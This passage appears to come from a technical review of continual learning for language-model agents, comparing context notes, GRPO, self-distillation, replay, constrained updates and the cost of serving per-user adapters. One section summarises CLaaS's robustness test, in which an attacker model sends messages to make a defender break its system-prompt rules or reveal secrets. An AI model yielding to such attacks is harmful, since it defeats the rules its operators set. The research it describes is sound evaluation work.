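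In Tablan and colleagues' tests, the rules helped with the same problem when it came back but did little for a different one. Late in the first pass, the memory already held rules from most of the other tasks, yet first-pass success was close to that of the agent without memory, so the agents can't have learned much about banking in general. Tablan and colleagues argue that the agents still did more than store the answers to tasks they were about to see again, because the customer's words change each time and the agent must recognise the situation. Each model also did better with the other's rules than with none.

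That is still valuable for a bank whose customers keep asking the same things. Real corrections would be less reliable, though, because the corrections in this test came from a program that always had the right answer and pointed out where the agent had departed from it. Each version of the test ran only once, and the researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

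Whether condensing a history works better than keeping it whole seems to depend on the task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several memory methods with pasting the most similar past attempts into the context of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. Condensed lessons could do better than pasting on web tasks, but several of the methods did worse on tool-use tasks.

### Context and weights under one set of rules

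None of these tests changed any weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, did compare the two ways of learning directly. Their study, from Apple and the University of California San Diego, is dated 17 November. It used Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four existing benchmarks:

- 22 bug fixes in xarray, a Python code library
- 21 file-handling tasks in a simulated set of apps
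- 22 measurement tasks in a text-based laboratory
- 44 repairs of faulty queries to one financial database

The agent attempted each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the environment. The researchers recorded the share of attempts that succeeded before letting the agent learn from them, so every score measures how much earlier tasks helped with a new one. The agent then made 16 more attempts at the same task, which weren't scored, and learned from those too before moving on. Self-distillation got a third round. Each method went through each environment in the same five random orders.

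To learn through context, the agent kept whole transcripts of past attempts, with their results, in up to 75,776 tokens. The researchers tried four ways of managing that space. The agent kept either the highest-scoring attempt from every round or one success per task, and when the space was full it either dropped the oldest transcripts or stopped adding new ones. The best combination was keeping one success per task and adding no more once the space was full.

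The agent learned through its weights by training an adapter that carried over from task to task. One version used GRPO, which fits this set-up because there are always 16 attempts to compare. The other used self-distillation, with a teacher that received either a successful attempt at the same task or the grader's feedback.

The table gives success rates in per cent, using the best context policy wherever the agent kept transcripts.

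| | Code library | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and self-distillation | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Context and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

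Context alone added 20.6 points, GRPO alone added 8.2, and self-distillation alone lowered the mean. Context clearly outperformed GRPO on these tasks, since the gap between them is far larger than the differences between task orders.

The advantage of combining the two is less certain. Adding GRPO to the best context policy gained 2.2 points on average, but the result ranged from a loss of 0.6 in one task order to a gain of 6.7 in another, and five orders are too few to rule out luck. GRPO also raised the mean for the other three context policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points, which strengthens the case. The largest average gain came with a policy that kept failed attempts as well as successes, so GRPO may help most when the notes are poor.

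Self-distillation ran for three training steps per task and GRPO ran for eight, so the results compare two particular training recipes and don't show that self-distillation is worse in general.

### Fewer lookups, fewer checks

Transcripts mainly saved the agent from finding out the same things again. In the apps, the frozen model kept looking up how each app's commands worked, while the agent with transcripts soon did so very rarely. On the laboratory's last task, in one of the task orders, the agent with transcripts looked around an average of 1.88 times per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts. The agent trained with GRPO alone looked around an average of 5.12 times and succeeded in five.

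The same habit led the agent to skip steps it still needed. In the database environment, it increasingly submitted repairs without running a query to test them. An agent that has seen ten past repairs in its context can write an eleventh that looks right, but it can't tell from the transcripts whether the new query returns the right rows.

Adding GRPO restored much of the checking, but the agent still made few lookups. It ran database queries more often, reran tests after editing code, and looked at the result of its changes in the apps. All 16 attempts start with the same transcripts, so if the attempts that include a check succeed more often, GRPO makes checking more likely.

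In one task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people and request the money from three roommates. In the published attempt, the agent with transcripts requested $31.25 from each roommate, then finished. That is the right share of a $125 bill, so the agent may have copied the amount from an earlier task. With GRPO added, the agent requested the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before finishing. It succeeded in all 16 attempts, compared with 10 with transcripts alone.

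However, only about 44 per cent of those attempts included a final check of the result, so checking can't be the whole explanation. On the last database task in the same order, the agent with transcripts and GRPO ran a query in every attempt and solved 2 of 16, while the agent with transcripts and self-distillation never ran one and solved 6. Mirtaheri and colleagues say their records don't establish what caused the gains. To find out, someone would have to force the agent to check, or prevent it from checking, and compare the results.

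They also suggest why self-distillation didn't restore checking. The teacher has often seen a successful attempt at the task, so it has less need to look anything up. An agent trained to match the teacher may learn to skip the same lookups without having their results. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain the sharp fall in the apps, where self-distillation led to more wrong submissions.

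GRPO alone did little to reduce lookups, though weights can store the information that agents look up. *String* (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on records of work with one set of software tools. Qwen3.5-4B then generated 122 tokens per task instead of 346, because it no longer had to explore the interface, and it solved 14 of 20 test tasks instead of 12. The difference in tasks solved is too small to mean much, but all four models used at most half as many tokens as before. The GRPO agents in the Apple study got the same reward whether they succeeded quickly or slowly, as long as they stayed within the limits, so training didn't directly reward them for exploring less.

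### The database and longer streams

The database was the only environment where GRPO alone beat context alone, by 33.1 per cent to 32.7. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the database also had about twice as many tasks as the other environments. When the agent kept the best attempt from each round, its transcripts filled the available context after about 16 of the 44 tasks. GRPO has no such limit and kept updating the weights to the end.

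A longer series of tasks might therefore favour weights, but the database also differed in other ways. The agent had only five turns per attempt, and each repair depended on data that earlier transcripts might not cover. The researchers also ran two longer series, one of 32 bug fixes in another code library and one of 64 repairs for a database of toxic chemicals. Adding GRPO to context gained 6.4 and 4.3 points in these series, more than the 2.2-point average in the main test. They ran each series in only one order, so this is only tentative evidence that GRPO becomes more useful over time.

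At the other extreme, a short history was enough to help on the code library. The transcripts are so long that an agent that stopped adding them when it ran out of space could keep only about three earlier tasks. It still succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time, against 13.4 per cent without learning.

Much of what it learned there may have had nothing to do with the library. The agent had 40 turns per bug, and the frozen model often ran out before it submitted anything. When the researchers gave the model transcripts from the apps, the laboratory or the database, its success on the code library also rose. Those transcripts contain no facts about xarray, but they show an agent finishing a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have gained so little on the software series in *Continual Learning Bench* because it already knew how to finish tasks.

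Once an agent has trained with its notes in the context, the weights and the notes may also depend on each other. The researchers took eight agents that had used both and retested them on tasks they had already seen. All eight did worse when they lost either the transcripts or the adapter. With one of the context policies, the agent for the code library scored 43.8 per cent with both, 32.1 with only the adapter and 23.6 with only the transcripts. In the apps, the adapter alone did worse than the original model, so deleting such an agent's notes doesn't simply restore the model from before it had notes.

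### CLaaS: weight updates that reuse old experience

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, June 2026) found the opposite. On its task, changing the weights helped a lot and adding notes to the context didn't help at all.

With CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), an agent sends its requests to the system as it would to any model provider, and the system trains an adapter on the results in the background. Live work allows only one attempt at each task, so the system stores past attempts in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly, a method called experience replay.

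Each response goes into the buffer with its score. Once the buffer holds 32 examples, the trainer starts drawing random batches of 32 to update the adapter. The server loads each new version without stopping. The system deletes an example after a fixed number of updates, called the maximum age. As in OpenClaw-RL, training doesn't delay the agent, because it runs on a separate GPU.

Replayed data is off-policy, and the reinforcement learning methods correct for this with the ratio

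ρ = probability under the current weights / probability when the attempt was made

Suppose the model gave a certain response a probability of 0.10, the response succeeded, and training has since raised the probability to 0.15, so the ratio of new to old is 1.5. Once this ratio passes 1.2 for a successful response, the example no longer raises the probability, so one lucky success can't dominate the training however often the trainer draws it.

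The test measured how well a model follows rules under pressure. The defending model, Qwen3-8B, had a system prompt with several rules, such as a required format or something it must not reveal. Another language model sent it up to three messages meant to make it break a rule, and was told after each one whether the attack had worked. A program checked the answers. The untrained defender kept to its rules 54.3 per cent of the time against a single message and 27.2 per cent of the time against three.

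The defender went through 100 such situations in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved and tested a version after each group. In the table, "new situations" is a version's average success on the groups it had not yet reached. "Forgetting" is the drop from a group's best score to its last, in percentage points. The final score covers all 100 situations.

| | New situations | Forgetting | Final score |
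|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Notes in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are reinforcement learning methods that can learn from one attempt at a time. Self-distillation, the worst method in the Apple study, was by far the best here. It also worked well in situations that were new to the model, so the model had not just memorised the right answers.

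The forgetting figures are less convincing. The measure subtracts the last of several test results from the best, so random variation alone produces some apparent forgetting. The agent with notes barely improved on the untrained model, so it had little to forget.

Replay made a large difference to the final score:

| Maximum age, in updates | REINFORCE++ | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 45.3% |
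| 5 | 35.8% | 52.1% |
| 25 | 43.9% | 68.4% |
| 50 | training collapsed | 75.2% |

An agent with only a hundred conversations needs to reuse old data, which Cursor discards. But how old the data should be depends on the training method, and a setting that was best for self-distillation made the model trained with REINFORCE++ collapse. A company that ran this training unattended for each of its users would need to detect such a collapse quickly.

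### Why the results point in opposite directions

Even with a maximum replay age of one update, self-distillation reached 45.3 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for notes. Replay therefore explains the size of CLaaS's gains, but not why changing the weights worked better than keeping notes in the context.

The kind of lesson probably matters more. In the Apple study, the useful lessons were facts and procedures, such as which command lists the files in an app, and an agent can read those in a transcript and apply them. The defender in CLaaS already had all its rules in its context but didn't consistently follow them. Every failure came with nearly the same advice, that the message was an attack and that the system's instructions take priority. Self-distillation suits a single lesson like this that applies to every case, whereas in the Apple study the teacher saw the solution to one particular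 task.

The notes in CLaaS were also worse than the Apple agent's, which were whole transcripts of successful work. The CLaaS defender had a list of past attacks and verdicts, without its own earlier answers, in a prompt limited to 20,000 tokens. The list therefore contained no example of a good defence, and a small model may find it hard to follow its rules after pages of text written to make it break them. Fallah and colleagues report no test with examples of successful defences, or with one short reminder in place of the list, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

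CLaaS also tuned the weight methods by hand, trying eight values for the maximum age and five for the learning rate, and found that both settings mattered a lot. The Apple study used one learning rate throughout. It also scored every task from the start, which favours context because a transcript helps with the very next task. CLaaS scored only the last version of the model, so a slow start did not lower the score.

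The two studies suggest putting facts and procedures in the context and using training to change habits. The behaviour in the Apple study fits this, since transcripts supplied the facts and GRPO restored the habit of checking. But the evidence comes from two small models and very different tasks. The most useful next test would run CLaaS's replay on Apple's tasks and use Apple's full transcripts on CLaaS's tasks.

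### The comparison that is still missing

In practice, many companies are choosing between a small model trained on their own work and a frozen frontier model with good notes. No published study appears to have compared the two. The Apple study used one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the longest series in its main test had 44 tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* used frontier models but included no systems that update their weights. It accepts such systems, but in late November 2026 Snorkel AI still listed the same 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7.

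MetaClaw's test comes closest to comparing a fine-tuned model with a frozen frontier model. In it, a trained Kimi K2.5 finished slightly behind a frozen GPT-5.2 with skills. But Kimi K2.5 is so large that this result is weak evidence about models that a company could train cheaply.

On ordinary software repairs, the frontier model would probably do better. The best version of Qwen3.5-9B fixed 39.9 per cent of the xarray bugs after learning in both ways. Asawa and colleagues describe the pass-or-fail score on a similar series of repository bugs as saturated, meaning that the best models already solve too many of the bugs for the score to distinguish between the models. The small model would have to learn general skills that the frontier model already has, as well as the facts about one company.

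A fair comparison would therefore need tasks that depend on local knowledge or habits, and both systems would need the same feedback from real users. The agents in the Apple study learned from hidden tests, which most workplaces don't have, and from 32 or more attempts at every task. Without those, the small model would have less to train on, while the frontier model could still use a correction it received only once. The comparison would also have to include cost, because the frontier model has to process its notes with every request.

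## Losing old skills and keeping outdated facts: a test in stages

A model that keeps training can lose a skill it still needs, or it can keep giving an answer that is no longer true. Most research on continual learning concerns lost skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 paper from a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, tests for both problems. It runs eight methods through the same series of stages. Some of the methods change the model's context, and others change its weights.

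### Backward and forward transfer

In this kind of test, the model trains on one stage after another. After each stage the researchers test it on all of them, including those still to come. R_i,j is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and R_0,j is the accuracy before any training. Suppose a coding agent trains on Python, then on database queries, then on Java, with these invented results in per cent:

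| | Python | Database queries | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| After Python | 70 | 34 | 48 |
| After database queries | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| After Java | 52 | 50 | 80 |

Backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score on each earlier stage with the score just after the agent trained on it. With K stages,

BWT = [(R_K,1 − R_1,1) + … + (R_K,K−1 − R_K−1,K−1)] / (K − 1)  
= [(52 − 70) + (50 − 65)] / 2 = −16.5

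Forward transfer (FWT) is the head start that earlier stages give the agent on a stage it hasn't trained on yet:

FWT = [(R_1,2 − R_0,2) + … + (R_K−1,K − R_0,K)] / (K − 1)  
= [(34 − 30) + (56 − 50)] / 2 = 5

This agent lost an average of 16.5 points on Python and database queries after learning them, and began each new stage 5 points ahead of the untrained model. A frozen model scores zero on both measures, so a backward transfer near zero can mean either that a method forgot nothing or that it never learned anything. Only the accuracies can distinguish the two cases.

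### Eight methods on one model

All the methods started from Qwen3-8B with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, except in the last of the four tests.

| Method | How it learns | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites its instructions and keeps the version that scores best | Prompt |
| ACE | Adds, keeps and drops lessons in a playbook | Prompt |
| SFT | Imitates correct answers (ordinary fine-tuning) | All weights |
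| SDFT | Self-distillation, with the model from the previous stage as teacher | All weights |
| GRPO | Reinforces the better of several attempts | All weights |
| SDPO | Prefers its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones | All weights |
| Cartridges | Compresses the training material into a block of stored activations | Activations added to the context |
| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights while it reads each input | Some weights |

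SDPO usually means self-distillation policy optimization, in which a model learns to match its own predictions after it has seen a correct solution or other feedback. The Berkeley researchers also list SDPO with the self-distillation methods, but they define it as sequential DPO (direct preference optimization). Their model writes eight answers to each question, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable relative to the low-scoring ones, without using a teacher that has seen a solution. Only SDFT therefore supports their finding that "distillation-based" methods accumulate knowledge.

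The four methods that train all the weights got 500 examples per stage and made about 16 updates. Cartridges and In-place TTT also got the material from all earlier stages again, so their stability is less impressive than it looks.

### Three unrelated skills

The first test covered tool calls, then questions about company finances, then biology. GEPA's accuracy on finance rose by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, then fell nearly to its starting level after the biology stage. ACE also improved on finance and then declined, though it was a little more stable. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. Cartridges and In-place TTT mostly stayed flat or declined.

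GEPA's loss is less serious than the same loss in a trained model. The model's weights never changed, so an operator who had saved the finance prompt could load it again and recover the whole gain. The test carries only the latest prompt into the next stage. A right answer in the wrong format is also marked wrong. Each subject has its own format, so part of the apparent loss may come from the latest prompt favouring the biology format.

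SDFT's exact performance is also uncertain. The tool-call test had 50 questions, so a score between 55 and 60 per cent has a standard error of about seven points.

### Facts that have changed

The second test used four copies of Wikipedia, made between November 2025 and February 2026, after the model's training data ended. For each interval, the researchers collected facts that had changed and tested the model on 50 of them and on 50 facts that had stayed the same. They call the failure to replace an old fact "catastrophic memorizing".

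The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that appear in the right answer) with recall (the share of the right answer's words that the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the right answer is "Buenos Aires" and the model writes "Buenos Aires Argentina", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In the main version, an answer counted as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5.

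GEPA scored highest on changed facts, with 0.18 in the first interval and 0.24 in the third, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also selected prompts by their scores on a validation set of changed facts, apparently the same set used for the published results. SDFT's score on stable facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO was the best of the methods that change weights. On changed facts it averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second interval, and its score on stable facts did not fall as a result.

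Many Wikipedia edits only reformat a page, so the researchers repeated the test with a cleaned set of facts and partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of stable facts, but neither SDFT nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the changed ones. GRPO and the preference-based SDPO scored about 0.22 in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. GRPO's score dipped in the second interval, where it had done best in the first test, so the differences between months are probably noise.

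Even at 0.22, the model got most of the changed facts wrong. The researchers don't say whether the 50 test facts were among the 500 the model trained on. If they weren't, no method could have done well, because a model can't work out one town's new mayor from another's.

GRPO's lead is also odd, because GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all eight attempts give the old mayor's name. Its gains probably came from facts the model already got right in some attempts, or from a better style of answer. The test is therefore good evidence that these methods replace facts poorly, but weaker evidence for GRPO's ability to replace them.

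### Gradual drift and an agent's own actions

In the third test, the model had to read a company's annual report and predict whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. The model trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. The untrained model was correct about half the time.

GRPO got worse on both past and future years because it reinforces correct answers whatever the reasoning behind them. If a healthy company's shares fall because the whole market falls, for example, GRPO reinforces every attempt that answered "down". GEPA added general advice about reading financial reports, which didn't help. ACE improved on past years but not on future ones.

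SDFT stayed near 50 per cent on past years, while its accuracy on future years climbed to about 62 per cent. But the data ended in 2020, so the last future-year score can cover only one year and 50 reports. A model that always gave the same answer would also beat 50 per cent in any year when most shares moved in the direction it predicted. Cartridges stayed between 55 and 58 per cent on both past and future years, which looks more reliable.

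In the fourth test, an agent's own actions changed the environment. In a copy of Gmail, for example, the agent had to create a label, rename it and then apply the renamed label to an email. A program checked the state of the app after each step, and the agent passed only if every step was correct.

| Length of chain | Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 60.0% |
| 3 steps | 40.0% |
| 5 steps | 20.0% |
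| 10 steps | 6.7% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent on three-step chains. The researchers call this test the closest to real use, but both agents learned before the test began. Qwen3-8B learned by imitating successful sessions by much larger models. The playbook came from a run with no separate test set, so some of the gain may come from practice on the same chains. The results show that earlier experience helps an agent through a long task, but the test did not cover agents that update themselves as their own actions change their surroundings.

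### Why training on its own answers protects a model

SDFT comes from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, published in January. It is self-distillation from demonstrations, such as an expert's answer c to a question x. The teacher sees both, while the student sees only x and writes the answer along which training compares their predictions:

L = KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

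Here π stands for the model's probabilities and KL for the divergence between them. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results when they swapped the two sides of the formula. They also update the teacher slowly toward the student during training, whereas the Berkeley version keeps the previous stage's model as the teacher.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes every word of the expert's answer more probable, including phrasing that doesn't affect correctness. Copying that phrasing changes the model's weights a lot, which harms other skills that depend on them. In SDFT, the student generates its own answer, and the teacher's predictions differ from the student's mainly where that answer goes wrong, so the update can be smaller.

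On a set of tool-call problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 per cent without a demonstration and 100 per cent with one. The fine-tuned model's predictions had a KL divergence of 1.26 nats from the original model's, compared with 0.68 nats for the SDFT teacher's. The student did worse when Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on answers written by the same teacher than when it trained on its own answers, so the on-policy data contributes to the result as well as the teacher.

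One model then learned science questions, tool calls and medical reasoning in turn. With SDFT it kept each skill while it learned the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning quickly lost the earlier ones. SDFT also taught the model new facts, from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025:

| | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
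| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Two differences may explain why this result doesn't match SDFT's failure on Wikipedia's changed facts. These disasters were new to the model, so it had no old answer to replace. The training material was also about five times as long as the articles, while the Berkeley model was trained on each changed fact once, as a bare question and answer.

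SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as much time, because the student has to write answers during training. Its results also depend on how well the model uses a demonstration. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights scored lower with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while one with 14 billion scored seven points higher. Some students picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" and used them when they had been given no text. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains.

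### Self-distillation against GRPO

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with other ways of learning from demonstrations, but not with GRPO. In July 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared GRPO with the usual form of SDPO, in which the teacher sees a correct solution (*Denser ≠ Better*). They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The table shows the average score over ten tests.

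| After training on | GRPO | SDPO, fixed teacher | SDPO, moving teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| Mathematics | 64.5 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Science | 66.9 | 67.0 | 55.3 |
| Tool use | 69.1 | 59.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding | 69.9 | 52.6 | 0.0 |

GRPO's average score rose at every stage. SDPO with a fixed teacher kept up with GRPO for two stages, then its average fell well below the starting level. Its tool-use score ended at 9.9 per cent, compared with 48.9 per cent before any training.

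With the moving teacher, which blended in 5 per cent of the student's weights after each update, the model collapsed and endlessly repeated the formatting command that marks a final answer in mathematics. The student had learned to use the command often, the blended weights passed this tendency to the teacher, and the teacher's predictions then reinforced it.

The comparison isn't even, however. Wang, Zhao and colleagues gave SDPO a learning rate ten times GRPO's, following the paper that introduced SDPO. They also used four times as many questions per update for SDPO. Larger steps cause more forgetting with any method, so some of SDPO's forgetting may come from these settings.

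They also give a theoretical reason to expect more forgetting from self-distillation. Suppose a model has two right answers to a question, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and two wrong ones, with 0.4 and 0.2. It is right 40 per cent of the time. If z is that share and α is the share we want, the smallest change that reaches α multiplies every right answer by α/z and every wrong one by (1 − α)/(1 − z). For α = 0.8, the factors are 2 and 1/3:

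0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 → 0.6, 0.2, 0.13, 0.07

The KL divergence from the original is about 0.33. A teacher shown the less common right answer might instead set targets of 0.1, 0.7, 0.13 and 0.07. The model would still be right 80 per cent of the time, but the divergence would be 1.03, about three times as large. GRPO rewards both right answers equally, so its reward doesn't push the model towards the larger change. But the theorem doesn't prove that GRPO finds the smallest change. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also assume, based on earlier experiments, that a larger divergence means more forgetting.

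The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen3-4B that doesn't reason before it answers. After three stages, this model averaged 71.8 with GRPO, 11.6 with SDPO and zero with ordinary fine-tuning. On-policy data therefore seems to help, but the training objective also matters. The Apple study also found GRPO safer than self-distillation, though CLaaS found the reverse in its test of a single repeated lesson.

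### Updates that obey a constraint and still forget

Another approach is to forbid updates that would harm an old skill. If h is the gradient of the loss on some old examples, a small update u changes that loss by about h · u. The training program can therefore take the update v that the new task calls for and, if h · v is positive, remove the harmful part:

u = v − (h · v / ‖h‖²) h

The rule makes h · u zero, but this keeps the old loss unchanged only for infinitely small steps. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its old loss is (x² + y²)/2. At (1, 0), the loss is 0.5 and h is (1, 0). If training on the new task would produce a step of (0.2, 0.5), the rule reduces it to (0, 0.5), but the old loss still rises to 0.625. If the program reuses the stored h for a second step of the same kind, the model reaches (1, 1) and the old loss is 1, double its starting value, even though both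 steps met the constraint exactly.

In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (October 2026), Ma, Liu and colleagues found this failure in real models. They trained models with 7 billion weights to label the sentiment of texts with code words. All 8,192 constrained updates met the constraint, but the Mistral model kept only 3.80 to 4.35 per cent of the answers it had previously got right. In a matched experiment, training with no constraint kept 5.43 per cent. Without protection, the model used the new codes in 886 of 960 answers to unrelated questions.

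The constraint worked much better when applied before Adam, the program that turns gradients into updates by rescaling each gradient and combining it with earlier ones. Constraining the gradient before Adam kept 97.83 per cent of the old answers, while constraining the finished update kept 7.07 per cent. On two stricter sets of 60 questions, the figures were 54.58 and 3.65 per cent.

The model with constrained gradients had a good final score, but after 16 of the 128 updates it had kept only 29.89 per cent of the old answers. A developer who finishes training and then tests the model before release would not notice this temporary drop, but an agent that works while it trains would be using the damaged model.

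### With the old data and without it

A central developer can avoid much of this by training on old and new data together. It can also correct or delete outdated documents before training. None of the four papers tested full retraining on all the data, but Ma and colleagues tested a small version, called replay, that mixes in a few old examples.

In one experiment, a model learned to classify news, then judge sentiment, then extract information. Its backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after later training, was −21.88 points without protection and −1.17 with 10 per cent replay of earlier data. Two methods that protect chosen directions in the weights also improved the average, but one mainly preserved performance on the sentiment task and the other on the news task. The experiment had only two runs per method, though replay's effect was large.

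Small amounts of replay were enough in the code-word experiment:

| Old examples, relative to new ones | Old answers kept by Mistral |
|---|---|
| 2% (42 examples) | 84.24% |
| 5% (108 examples) | 97.28% |
| 10% (228 examples) | 98.37% |
| 20% (512 examples) | 98.91% |

The old-answer test behind these figures had only 23 questions, repeated over eight training runs. On the two stricter sets, replay kept 73.96 per cent. Replay also worsened results on two other tasks. When the model learned to extract information, 97.92 per cent of its answers in the stricter sets were exactly right without replay, but 75.21 per cent were with it. Some of the answers that were not exactly right had the right content in the wrong form.

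An agent built on an open-weight model usually can't get the original training data, but it can replay other examples of the old skills instead. Ma and colleagues did this with Mistral, whose developer doesn't publish its training data. An agent's operator could assemble a few hundred questions with known answers and add the agent's own successful work. This protects only the skills that someone thought to include. The operator must also remove outdated examples, because replay preserves old facts just as it preserves old skills.

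The original checkpoint can also be used after ordinary fine-tuning, in a method called re-invocation. The fine-tuned model answers general questions and is trained to match the original model's predictions. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this restored some of the lost ability but not all. Real answers seem to protect old skills better than the old model's predictions do. When Ma and colleagues shifted half the weight from replayed answers to such predictions, the loss on old tasks was higher.

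The operator can also go part of the way back. If W₀ is the old set of weights and W₁ the new one, a merged model uses

W = W₀ + s(W₁ − W₀)

with s between 0 and 1. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried s = 0.5 on the model they had trained on mathematics with SDPO. Its score on a difficult science test, which training had lowered from 62.9 to 58.7, recovered to 62.3. Its score on competition mathematics fell from 56.4 to 51.7, still far above the original 32.7. Merging takes no old data and almost no computing. But a logic test recovered only from 74.5 to 76.4, compared with 81.6 before training, so the operator still needs tests of the old skills to choose s.

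None of these remedies helps a model replace an outdated fact, and merging tends to bring the old one back. For facts that change, it is safer to leave the weights unchanged and put the current document in the context. In Shenfeld and colleagues' test, this method gave the best results, although the search always found the right article. SDFT did almost as well, but the model would need more training each time a fact changed.

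## What it costs to run a different model for every user

Retraining one model whenever a fact changes is already expensive. If each user has a separate model that keeps learning, the provider has to train, store and run all of them, and it may lose the savings from serving everyone with the same weights.

### Why a shared model is cheap to serve

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory and multiply the input by them. Reading takes longer than multiplying, so with a single user the GPU's arithmetic units are mostly idle. If 64 users are each waiting for a token, the GPU can read the weights once and use them for all 64, which engineers call batching.

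In *Punica*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that increasing the batch from one request to 32 raised the time for one step only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts. For longer texts it rose from 17 to 34 milliseconds, because the GPU also has to read each user's own stored context. Batching saves less when a model reads a prompt, because the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens at once, so even one user keeps it fully busy.

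Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and stores each in 2 bytes, for a total of 16 GB. Each user's adapter has rank 16 and covers four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 in each of 32 layers. As one such matrix needs 131,072 adapter weights, the whole adapter has

131,072 × 4 × 32 ≈ 16.8 million weights

and takes up 34 MB. For a batch of 64 users, the GPU has to read these amounts at every step:

| What the 64 users run | Weights read per step | Time at 4 TB per second |
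|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 16 GB | 4 ms |
| One base model and 64 adapters | 18.1 GB | 4.5 ms |
| 64 full private copies | 1,024 GB | 256 ms |

The private copies would need at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, plus memory for the users' contexts. Those GPUs would read in parallel, so nobody would wait a quarter of a second for each token, but the provider would be paying for at least 13 GPUs to do work that one could do if the users shared a model.

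The difference in storage is even larger. A million adapters take up about 34 TB, while a million full copies take up 16,000 TB. Continual training adds to the storage that adapters need. To resume a user's training, the provider also has to keep the two running averages that Adam stores for every trained weight. At 4 bytes each, these averages take up 134 MB per user, four times the size of the adapter. If the provider kept every nightly version of every adapter for a year, so that it could undo a bad update, the adapters alone would take up about 12,000 TB.

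While an agent is working, an adapter can use much less GPU memory than notes do. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B needs 0.16 GB of memory for a context of 1,024 tokens. At that rate, the 34 MB adapter uses as much memory as about 215 tokens of notes. The transcripts in the Apple study, which could fill 75,776 tokens, would need about 12 GB on this model. The gap varies because some newer models store their context more compactly, but long private notes reduce the savings from batching too.

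### Many adapters in one batch

For a single user, the cheapest way to run an adapter is to add it to the base model's weights, after which the model runs exactly as fast as before. With many users, this would create a separate set of weights for each. Serving software therefore leaves the two apart. For user i, with input xᵢ, it computes

yᵢ = W xᵢ + Bᵢ (Aᵢ xᵢ)

The matrix W is the same for everyone, so the GPU reads it once for the whole batch. It then adds the contribution of each user's own Aᵢ and Bᵢ. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that computing these contributions doesn't fit into the batched multiplication by W and needs separate GPU programs.

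Punica, one of the earliest systems to serve many adapters at once, groups the requests that use the same adapter and runs the different groups side by side. Chen and colleagues found that a batch ran at almost the same speed whether its users all shared one adapter or each used a different one. On the same GPUs, Punica produced 12 times as many tokens as existing systems, which treated each fine-tuned version as a separate model, and it added 2 milliseconds per token. Moving an adapter from the server's main memory to the GPU also took about 2 milliseconds. Each generation step took around 30 milliseconds, so a new user's adapter could arrive while the GPU was still working on the previous token.

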